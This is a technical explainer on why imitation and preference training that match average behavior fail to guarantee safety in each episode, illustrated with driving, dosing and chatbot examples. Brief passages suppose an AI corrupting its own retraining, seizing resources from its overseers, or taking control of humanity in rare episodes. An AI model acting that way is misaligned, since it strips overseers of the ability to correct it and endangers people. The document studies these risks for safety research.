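# Matching Average Behavior versus Guaranteeing Each Episode in Imitation and Preference Training

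## What is averaged and what an episode guarantee promises

Imitation learning and preference learning train a machine from what people do or judge to be good, instead of from hand-written rules. In imitation learning, engineers record a demonstrator (a person or existing system that performs the task) and train a learner to act the same way. In preference learning, people called raters compare the system's outputs, and their choices supply the training signal. Both methods normally aim for the learner to resemble its demonstrators, or please its raters, on average over many cases.

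Many safety requirements rule out certain harms in every drive or conversation. A system can score very well on average and still violate such a requirement on rare occasions.

To train a self-driving car by imitation, a company records thousands of hours of human driving, pairing the camera images at each moment with what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. A neural network learns to predict the driver's action from the images, and the car drives by carrying out the predictions. A moment with a pedestrian in the road carries the same weight in the training loss as a moment on an empty highway.

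In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two chatbot answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score highly. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the usual objective as the average score over prompts and answers, minus a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting model. A terrible answer that occurs once in a million has a weight of one millionth in that average.

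### Policies, episodes and catastrophes

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the system, such as a drive, a robot task or a conversation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formal definition, in which an episode has a fixed number of steps and a cost function rates how unsafe each step was from 0 to 1. The cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps, though later steps may count for less. A policy's expected cost is the average cost of all the episodes it might produce. A limit on expected cost is among the most popular safety requirements in the field, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward and so fits existing algorithms.

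An episode is catastrophic if no number of good episodes can make up for its harm. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) describes a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses the word for any harm that cannot be repaired, which can be as limited as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle.

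An average-matching objective is a training goal that depends only on averages of behavior over episodes, prompts or raters. A per-episode guarantee bounds the harm in every episode, or in all but a stated small fraction of them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical version for robots, in which the robot must stay inside a set of safe states for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the fraction of runs that may fail.

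A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference. At each step an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. Suppose the limit on damage is 5. If the limit applies to every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right, and the damage is always 5. If the limit applies only to the average, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step also satisfies it and earns the same average reward. But under that policy, one episode in six does no damage, and about one in 38 does 20 units or more.

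Both policies have the same average reward and the same average damage, so an objective built from those two averages scores them equally. That doesn't mean training will produce the erratic one. What an objective permits, what training produces, and what a tester can verify afterwards are separate questions, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

### Four levels at which a promise can hold

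A claim that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 means little without a unit. For a self-driving car, the limit may apply per step, at each moment of a drive, or per episode, to the drive as a whole. For a chatbot, it may apply to every prompt, so that whatever a user types, the model's randomly sampled answer fails with at most that probability. Or it may apply only on average over the prompts users usually send.

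A small failure rate per step can produce a large failure rate per episode. If the chance of failure at each step is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of episodes contain a failure. At 10,000 steps, about 63% do. As Plaut and colleagues point out, the calculation holds even if the steps aren't independent, provided that each step's chance of failure is the chance given that nothing has failed so far.

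That proviso matters because test reports often give only the average fraction of steps that are unsafe, which is a weaker measure. If episodes last 1,000 steps and an average of 1 step in 10,000 is unsafe, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.1. Wachi and colleagues state that the chance of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so at most 10% of episodes fail. The true figure could be much lower. For example, if unsafe steps come in runs of 100, only one episode in 1,000 contains any.

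Designers can also use the same inequality to work back from a limit on episode failures to a limit for each step. To keep failures to at most 1% of episodes over 1,000 steps, a failure probability of no more than 1 in 100,000 at every step is enough. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for continuous risk monitoring, does this for three kinds of risk, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 300,000 per step for each kind. The method also subtracts a margin for error in the estimated probabilities, and that error must be no larger than the per-step limit itself. Splitting the risk evenly across steps is simple but can be wasteful, since some steps are far more dangerous than others.

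The average risk per step can fall toward zero even as catastrophe becomes nearly certain. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the second step, 1/3 at the third, 1/4 at the fourth and so on. The chance of surviving T steps is then 1/T. After 1,000 steps, the average risk per step is about 0.65% and still falling, but the chance that the agent has survived is only 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues build their theory on this distinction. Standard results in online learning, where an agent learns as it acts, guarantee that the average shortfall per step goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues require the total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a human mentor, which is a much stronger demand.

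Averaging over prompts also loses information. An average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 equally common prompts could mean that the model fails once in 10,000 tries on every prompt, or that it fails every time on one prompt and never on the rest. If answers get numerical harm scores, with positive scores for unsafe answers, negative scores can also offset positive ones. Nine answers scored −1 and one scored +5 average −0.4, which passes a limit of zero despite the unsafe answer.

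*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this effect "safety compensation" and reports it in practice. Near the end of fine-tuning under an averaged limit, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the paper's own method, which applies the limit to every prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead enforces safety only in expectation, arguing that a limit on every possible answer makes training focus on the single worst violation and become brittle.

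Even a single prompt has a failure rate, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent identical prompts to several models many times. Models with similar scores on the usual test, which samples each prompt one to three times, had substantially different failure rates. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples and settled at a higher value only after a moderate number of repeats. Broadwater counted gibberish and plain non-refusals as failures, so the rates reveal little about catastrophes, but they do show that one good answer is weak evidence about the next answer to the same prompt.

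Even a chatbot that fails in only one conversation in a million will produce about 1,000 failures in a billion conversations. That expected number is the same whether or not the failures are independent, but independence affects how much the actual number is likely to vary. If a single flaw causes all the failures, they may occur together when a phrase that triggers it becomes popular.

### The rule of three

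If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with zero complications.

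The two calculations fit together as follows.

| Failure rate per conversation | Expected failures in a billion conversations | Clean test conversations needed to support that rate as a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | about 3 billion |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. A public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts is large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate. For rare and catastrophic harms, the eight test suites Kaur audited were several orders of magnitude too small.

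Driving has the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

Such figures are calculated as if the clean trials were the only evidence. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objects that cars are always built with abundant precautions, so one should ask how much the miles add to the confidence engineers already had. The same contributor still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing claims based on far too little driving. The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never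 appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the result can be higher than the true frequency because the trial was small.

For a per-episode guarantee, each trial has to be a whole episode. Three million steps without a failure may come from only 3,000 drives of 1,000 steps each, and 3,000 drives without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate per drive.

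### When one failure is too many

Christiano's case against relying on averages starts from these difficulties. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge can tell whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. The judge is available during training but not while the agent is acting, since there is no time to review each move. Christiano scores a learning method by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He keeps them separate so that extra reward can't offset a higher risk of catastrophe.

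An enormous penalty for catastrophes changes which policy has the best average score in principle, but it doesn't help training find that policy if no catastrophe occurs in the practice episodes. With a penalty of a billion points, even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe lowers the average score by 1,000 points. Yet a learner that meets no catastrophe in 100,000 practice episodes gets the same training signal whether the penalty is a billion or zero. Christiano proposes searching for catastrophes before each real episode by running the agent in every possible environment, adding any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until none turns up. He shows that this process ends for a competent learner. The search is exponentially large, however, so in practice a second, adversarial system would have to look for likely failures, and he doesn't think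 this can work on its own.

Christiano's argument also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever happens in the world. A commenter on the post replied that this can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes and anything can happen, since some situations end badly regardless of what the agent does. The assumption becomes reasonable if the judge evaluates the agent's decisions instead. Christiano's own description suggests this reading, since it says a transcript should count only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations that it could fairly be expected to handle.

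Plaut and colleagues prove a related result. Learning by trial and error works only when mistakes are recoverable, because the agent cannot know whether an untried action would be disastrous. Letting the agent ask a mentor is not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while its rate of questions falls to zero.

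### When failures are recoverable

Christiano also gives the best-developed reply, in *Low-Stakes Alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over long periods counts, and if those periods are much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain. Then nobody has to foresee the difficult cases. When the world changes, the system does badly for a while, engineers retrain it on what went wrong, and the total harm in the meantime is small.

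He aims for a system whose total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved system, is at most a constant times ρk√T. Here ρ is the most value that one decision can lose, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. Leaving out the constant, with ρ = 1 and k = 100, the bound after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is 0.01 per decision. If one decision can lose all the value at stake, ρ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

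Even in the low-stakes case, the bound is proved only for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Neural networks don't have that property, though Christiano offers heuristic reasons to expect a similar result for them. He also warns that a series of small decisions, none of which people understand, could still let things gradually get worse.

Christiano presents low stakes as a part of the problem to solve first, not as a description of the world. The assumption fails if a system can corrupt its own retraining or quickly seize resources from the people in charge of it, because they then lose the means to recover. In more ordinary cases, the two arguments apply to different failures of the same product. A car that brakes too sharply at yellow lights can annoy its passengers a thousand times before the next software update without doing much harm, but an update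 can't help a pedestrian the car has already hit.

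## Theory: what matching average features guarantees

Feature matching, a family of imitation methods from the 2000s, is a good first example of an average-matching objective because its guarantee can be proved in one line of algebra.

Training a car by reinforcement learning requires a reward, but hardly anyone can write down how much speed an extra meter of following distance is worth. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) instead asked the designer for a list of features, which is easier to provide. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the current state, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. They assumed that the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

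### Feature expectations and the bound

A policy's feature expectations are the totals that each feature reaches over an episode, averaged over all the episodes the policy might produce. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here π is the policy and φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return (the average total reward of an episode) is the same weighted sum of feature expectations, w·μ(π). Now suppose the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Then

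|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. So the learner's expected return is within ε of the demonstrator's for any such weights, and the learner doesn't need to find them.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary one. Each iteration finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then runs reinforcement learning with those weights to produce a new policy. The algorithm stops when the margin falls to ε.

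### Different episodes with the same averages

The finished collection may not contain a single policy that matches the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer either inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, or have the system mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so with the right probabilities they come within ε of the demonstrator's. With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

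The average can match even if no single episode resembles the demonstrator's. Suppose speed is the only feature and the demonstrator always drives at 60 mph. A mixture that drives at 20 mph on half its trips and at 100 mph on the other half has the same average. The bound also holds, because for any reward proportional to speed, the fast trips make up for the slow ones. A designer who foresees the problem can make each band of speeds a separate feature, and then the mixture no longer matches.

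Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that matching feature averages doesn't determine which of the matching policies to choose. Their method picks the most spread-out distribution over paths that matches those averages. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to exp(w·f), where w is the reward weights and f is the path's feature totals. Paths with equal reward are therefore equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The method produces a single randomized policy with the same guarantee on expected return as Abbeel and Ng's.

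This settles the ambiguity but doesn't make the episodes any more alike. If trips can have any steady speed from 20 to 100 mph and the average must be 60, the maximum-entropy answer is to use every speed in the range equally often. The method also ignores anything the features leave out. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and described each route by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. That is good evidence about which roads drivers prefer, but the counts don't include accidents, so two routes with the same counts would get the same probability even if one regularly ended in a collision.

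### From chosen features to occupancy measures

The obvious remedy for a missing feature is to have more features. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case, a separate feature for every combination of state and action. The feature expectations then become the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often, on average, the policy visits each combination:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

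Any cost that adds up step by step has an expected total of Σ ρ(s, a)c(s, a), where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under every such cost function. This holds without specifying features or bounding their weights.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a cost function from behavior) implicitly matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure. If the inferred cost can be any function of state and action, a learner that optimizes it, with a bonus for randomness, ends up with exactly that measure. In practice, exact matching is useless in a large environment, because a finite set of recordings leaves most state-action pairs at zero, so the learner would have to avoid them just because nobody had recorded them.

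Their method, known as GAIL, therefore minimizes a softer distance:

D_JS(ρ_learner, ρ_demonstrator) − λH(π)

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two measures are equal, and H measures the policy's randomness, weighted by λ. Training alternates between updating a classifier, which learns to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, and updating the policy, which takes a reinforcement learning step toward pairs that the classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which concerns imitation among several agents, still presents GAIL as this matching problem.

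### How a catastrophe gets through

These guarantees can fail to rule out a catastrophe because the features omit it, because the tolerance or the assumed weights are too loose, or because it depends on the whole history of an episode.

In the simplest case, the features omit something that matters. Suppose the only features are the shares of time a car spends in each lane. A driver who brakes for traffic and one who doesn't can match perfectly if both stay in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng show that their guarantee weakens gradually when the true reward includes something beyond the features. The learner's extra loss is at most a constant times the largest missing amount in any state. This bound is useful when the missing part is a slight preference about lanes, but it is of little use when the missing part is the harm of killing a pedestrian, because the largest missing amount is then enormous.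 Occupancy matching removes the problem only for harms that the state description records, so it doesn't help if the state leaves out pedestrians.

Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator illustrates the difficulty with tolerances. One of them drove for two minutes in a "nice" style, which made avoiding collisions the top priority, and had none. The learned policy's value for the collision feature was 0.0001. The reported values seem to be shares of driving time, and the simulator ran at ten steps a second, so this is about one colliding step every 17 minutes. Nearly all the mismatch was in other features, such as the left lane, where the demonstrator spent 13% of the time and the learner 9%. Over the six features in the paper's results, the learner's distance from the demonstrator was about 0.05. A learner that matched the lane shares perfectly but spent 5% of its time in collisions would have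 been equally close.

A tighter tolerance requires more demonstrations, because the demonstrator's own averages are only estimates. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the bound to hold with probability 1 − δ, where ε(1 − γ) is roughly the tolerance as a share of time. With 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for a tolerance of one tenth and about 19 billion for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The formula is very pessimistic, because it covers every feature at once and ignores the fact that a rare event's frequency varies little from sample to sample. The simulated cars learned recognizable styles from one demonstration each. Still, a two-minute drive without a collision is too short to distinguish a driver who never crashes from one who crashes every hour.

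The limit on the weights hides a similar problem. If a crash deserves a weight of 10,000 while ordinary features have weights around 1, a gap of 0.0001 in the crash feature matters as much as getting an ordinary feature completely wrong. Dividing all the weights by 10,000 brings them back within the limit, but ε must then shrink by the same factor to represent the same difference in performance. In the "nice" experiment, the weights behind the chosen policy penalized a collision only about 2.4 times as much as they rewarded being in the right lane. Abbeel and Ng don't present such weights as the demonstrator's real values, and their theory doesn't depend on their being so.

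GAIL's distance does not weight states by how bad they are, so a harmless detour counts the same as a head-on collision if the demonstrator never enters either state. Suppose a learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator except that it spends a small share p of its time in such a state. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon define it, is then about 0.69p. If p is one in a million, that is far too small to notice among ordinary estimation errors.

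Matching averages can still control rare events, because the average of a yes-or-no feature is a probability. Suppose "crashed" is itself a feature that switches on for one step when a crash ends the episode, and that it counts equally no matter when the crash happens. Its expectation is then the fraction of episodes that end in a crash. A learner that matches this expectation exactly has the same crash probability as the demonstrator, which is a per-episode guarantee. If it matches within ε, its crash probability is at most ε higher.

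Discounting weakens this slightly. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a crash at the start, so a learner could come closer to a safe demonstrator's average by crashing later. The learner also copies whatever crash rate it sees, because it aims to match the demonstrator. When Abbeel and Ng demonstrated a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator's collision feature was 0.117 and the learner's was 0.133.

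### Two doses

Some harms depend on a combination of steps. Suppose an episode has two steps, the agent can take a dose of a drug at each step, and two doses are fatal. The demonstrator always takes exactly one dose, at a step chosen at random. The recorded state is only the step number, so the occupancy measure has four entries (dose or no dose, at step one or step two), each equal to 1/2.

A memoryless learner, whose actions depend only on the current state, can reproduce all four entries by taking a dose with probability 1/2 at each step. A mixture in Abbeel and Ng's style can also reproduce them by choosing at the start of each episode to take both doses or neither.

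| Policy | No dose | One dose | Two doses (fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Memoryless learner | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Mixture of "both" and "neither" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

All three policies take one dose per episode on average, and any cost that adds up step by step has the same expected total under each of them. The occupancy measure narrows the death rate only to between 0% and 50%. More demonstrations wouldn't narrow this range, because there is no estimation error to reduce. GAIL's distance between the demonstrator and the learner that dies in a quarter of its episodes is zero.

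This doesn't contradict the theorem Ho and Ermon use, that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The theorem covers only memoryless policies, and the demonstrator isn't one, since at step two it has to remember whether it has already taken a dose. If the designer adds the number of doses so far to the state, a learner that matches the occupancy measure exactly never takes a dose at both steps, because the demonstrator never does. Even without this change, a learner that flips a coin at the start between "dose at step one only" and "dose at step two only" behaves just like the demonstrator, because the coin flip serves as its memory. But this mixture has the same occupancy measure as the deadly one, so matching that measure gives the learner no reason to prefer it.

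### Matching the whole distribution of returns

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes training the learner to match the expert's full distribution of returns, not only the average. An episode's return is its total reward, so the learner must reproduce how often each possible total occurs. The paper measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are piles of sand along a line, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves.

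Memoryless policies can't do this in general, and Lazzati and Metelli prove it with a three-step example. The environment first sends the agent, with equal probability, to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. Both lead to the same last state, where the agent can collect a reward of 1 or decline it. The demonstrator collects the last reward if it missed the earlier one and declines it otherwise, so its return is always 1. A memoryless learner's choice at the last state can't depend on the earlier reward. If it declines the last reward with probability q, its return is 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability (1 − q)/2. The Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the demonstrator's is 1/2 for every q. At q = 1/2 the learner matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and its returns have the same 25–50–25 split as the doses.

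They let the policy see the reward collected so far, along with the state and the step number, and prove that there is always a policy of this kind with exactly the demonstrator's return distribution. The running total can take a huge number of values, so their algorithms round it to a grid, which adds an error of at most the episode length times the grid spacing. The main results assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward function. They also show that a manageable number of demonstrations is enough when the reward is unknown but the environment's dynamics are known, though they have no practical algorithm for this case.

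A small Wasserstein distance does limit how often disasters happen, as long as a disaster makes the return much lower. Suppose the demonstrator's return is never below 4 and a disaster means a return of 1 or less. Every disastrous episode then has a return at least 3 below any of the demonstrator's, so a distance of ε allows disasters in at most ε/3 of episodes. To limit them to one in a million, ε has to be 0.000003. Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a disaster can't lower the return by more than the total reward of an ordinary episode.

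Lazzati and Metelli state a similar bound for CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes. If the distance is at most ε, the learner's and demonstrator's CVaRs differ by at most ε/α. With ε = 0.01, their averages over the worst 10% of episodes differ by at most 0.1. For the worst one in 1,000, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing if returns range from 0 to 5. Occupancy matching also loses precision in the tail. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte et al., 2018) proves that policies whose occupancy measures are within δ of each other can have CVaRs at least δ/α apart.

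A bound on total variation distance would give a stronger guarantee. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so a distance of ε would mean that the chance of a return below any threshold differs by at most ε. But Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some problems no algorithm can achieve this with a reasonable amount of data. With S states and H steps, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations can leave an expected distance of at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, even when the learner knows the environment and the reward perfectly. For 11 states and 11 steps, that is almost 10 billion demonstrations.

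In the problem used for the proof, the demonstrator's last action may depend on the entire path so far, all paths are equally likely, and every complete episode has a different return. Each path has at least a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, and the learner can only guess the last action on an absent path. The result applies to matching every detail of the distribution, but estimating, for example, how often a demonstrator crashes takes far less data.

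Lazzati and Metelli tested two algorithms on 50 randomly generated problems per setting. RS-BC counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state at each running total. RS-KT also uses the known dynamics of the environment to compute the policy whose returns best fit the recorded ones. They compared both with ordinary behavior cloning, which imitates the demonstrator's actions from the state and step number alone. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's returns after 10,000 demonstrations.

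| Problem | Behavior cloning | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 5 steps, demonstrator with memory | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 2 states, 20 steps, demonstrator with memory | 0.151 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| 50 states, 5 steps, demonstrator with memory | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 2 states, 5 steps, memoryless demonstrator | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

In the smallest problem, behavior cloning's error was 0.072 after 300 demonstrations and barely fell with the next 9,700, while RS-BC kept improving. With 300 states, however, RS-BC did little better than cloning even after 10,000 demonstrations (0.166 against 0.174), because it has to see each combination of state and running total before it can copy what the demonstrator does there. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT at that size. They measured only how well it would estimate the demonstrator's returns, which implies an error of at most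 about 0.016.

These are tiny artificial problems. The demonstrators with memory followed random rules, not cautious ones, and the distances are averages, so we can learn little from them about one-in-a-million episodes. Still, the experiments show that a learner without memory can have an error that no amount of data removes. When the demonstrator had no memory either, plain behavior cloning was the most accurate method at every sample size, and it didn't need to know the reward.

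## Theory: what maximum likelihood guarantees

Behavior cloning, the baseline in Lazzati and Metelli's experiments, needs no features, no reward and no access to the environment. It adjusts the learner's policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as the action and the text so far as the situation.

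### Log loss and KL divergence

The log loss for each recorded step is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to the demonstrator's action. The loss is 0 nats for an action with probability 1, 0.69 nats for probability 1/2, and 6.9 nats for probability 1/1,000. The losses over all recordings add up to the negative logarithm of their joint probability, so the policy with the lowest total loss is the one that makes the recordings most likely.

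With unlimited recordings, the average loss per episode is the loss the demonstrator's own policy would have, plus the KL divergence from demonstrator to learner:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(episode) × log[P(episode)/Q(episode)]

P and Q give the probability of each complete episode under the demonstrator and the learner, respectively. The demonstrator's own loss comes from the randomness in its behavior, and no learner can remove it. Maximum likelihood therefore minimizes the remaining loss, the KL divergence, which is zero only if the learner produces every episode exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

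This is a stricter standard than matching occupancy measures. In the two-dose example, the demonstrator produces each of its two possible episodes with probability 1/2, while the memoryless learner produces each of them with probability 1/4. The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the occupancy measures are identical. The log loss reflects this difference, but a policy that can't remember the first dose can't reduce it.

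KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the order that maximum likelihood uses, an episode that only the learner produces has P = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. It raises the divergence only indirectly, by taking probability away from the demonstrator's episodes. In the opposite order, which the penalties in preference training use, one such episode makes the divergence infinite.

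### What a small divergence allows

Suppose we sort all episodes into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and keep only the two totals. Merging outcomes in this way never increases a KL divergence. If the demonstrator's failure rate is p, the learner's is q and the KL divergence over whole episodes is ε, then

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ ε

For a demonstrator that never fails, the first term vanishes and the second becomes −log(1 − q), so

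q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows a failure rate of about 1%. For a language model, an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which allows failures in 63% of episodes. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million at that length would require an excess loss of about a billionth of a nat per token.

The divergence alone cannot give a better bound. If a learner causes a catastrophe with probability q at the start of each episode and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly, it produces each of the demonstrator's episodes with 1 − q times the demonstrator's probability. The divergence is therefore exactly −log(1 − q). Like GAIL's distance, the divergence does not depend on how bad an episode is.

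The 63% is a limit on what the loss permits, not a forecast. In a real language model with an excess loss of 1 nat per episode, most of the excess probably comes from harmless differences, such as how often the model picks one synonym over another, but we can't confirm that from the loss alone. For human text, testers can't even measure the excess precisely, because they see only the total loss and nobody knows how much of it comes from the writers' own unpredictability.

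In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an advanced imitator would probably imitate humans well, whereas a system that seized control of humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. They also rebut six arguments that some hidden process inside the imitator could take over its behavior. The event bound limits the first argument. A policy that seized control in one episode in a million would be a terrible imitation in that episode, but its average loss would be only a millionth of a nat higher.

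### How many demonstrations a guarantee takes

Real training uses a finite number of recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, calculate how close the learner gets, using the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of episodes:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(episode) − √Q(episode))²

They assume that the learner chooses from a finite list Π of candidate policies and that the demonstrator's policy is on the list. If the learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on n recorded episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

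D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of candidates. A bound of this kind on the KL divergence would be hard to get. If the learner gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does once in a billion episodes, the KL divergence is infinite, yet a few thousand recordings would almost never reveal the problem. The Hellinger distance barely changes.

Grouping episodes into successes and failures never increases the Hellinger distance D. If the demonstrator never fails, the squared distance after grouping is at least the learner's failure rate q, so q is at most D². If log(|Π|/δ) is 50, 10,000 recorded episodes guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%, and 100 million guarantee at most one in a million. Both figures are about 33 times the number of test episodes without a failure needed under the rule of three for the same rates.

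Some papers, including *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), put a factor of 1/2 in front of the sum. Under that definition, a distance of 0.01 allows a failure rate of about 2%, so anyone who applies these formulas has to check which definition a paper uses.

A value of 50 is also small. With δ = 5%, it corresponds to about 2.6 × 10²⁰ candidate policies, roughly as many as 68 yes-or-no settings can specify. A network with a million 8-bit weights has log|Π| of about 5.5 million, so a 1% guarantee would take more than a billion episodes. Counting every possible setting greatly overstates how much data networks usually need. Foster and colleagues also give bounds for infinite policy classes. For a simple linear class with d parameters, the bound shrinks roughly as d/n. In all these cases, though, a guarantee ten times stronger takes about ten times as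 many demonstrations.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

The length of an episode doesn't appear in this bound, although older theory suggested that long episodes were a serious problem for behavior cloning. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a learner with an error rate of ε per step in the demonstrator's situations may make up to T²ε errors in an episode of T steps. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane enters situations that the recordings don't cover, so it's more likely to make another mistake and drift further. In the worst case, one early mistake leads to a mistake at every later step. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 100 steps, that means an average of up to one error per episode, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't compound.

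For a failure that counts only once per episode, the difference is smaller. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and never fails. The learner can't fail until it first departs from the demonstrator's behavior, and the chance that it ever does so is at most Tε, or 1% in this example. Compounding affects only what happens after that first mistake, so it can't push the failure rate above 1%.

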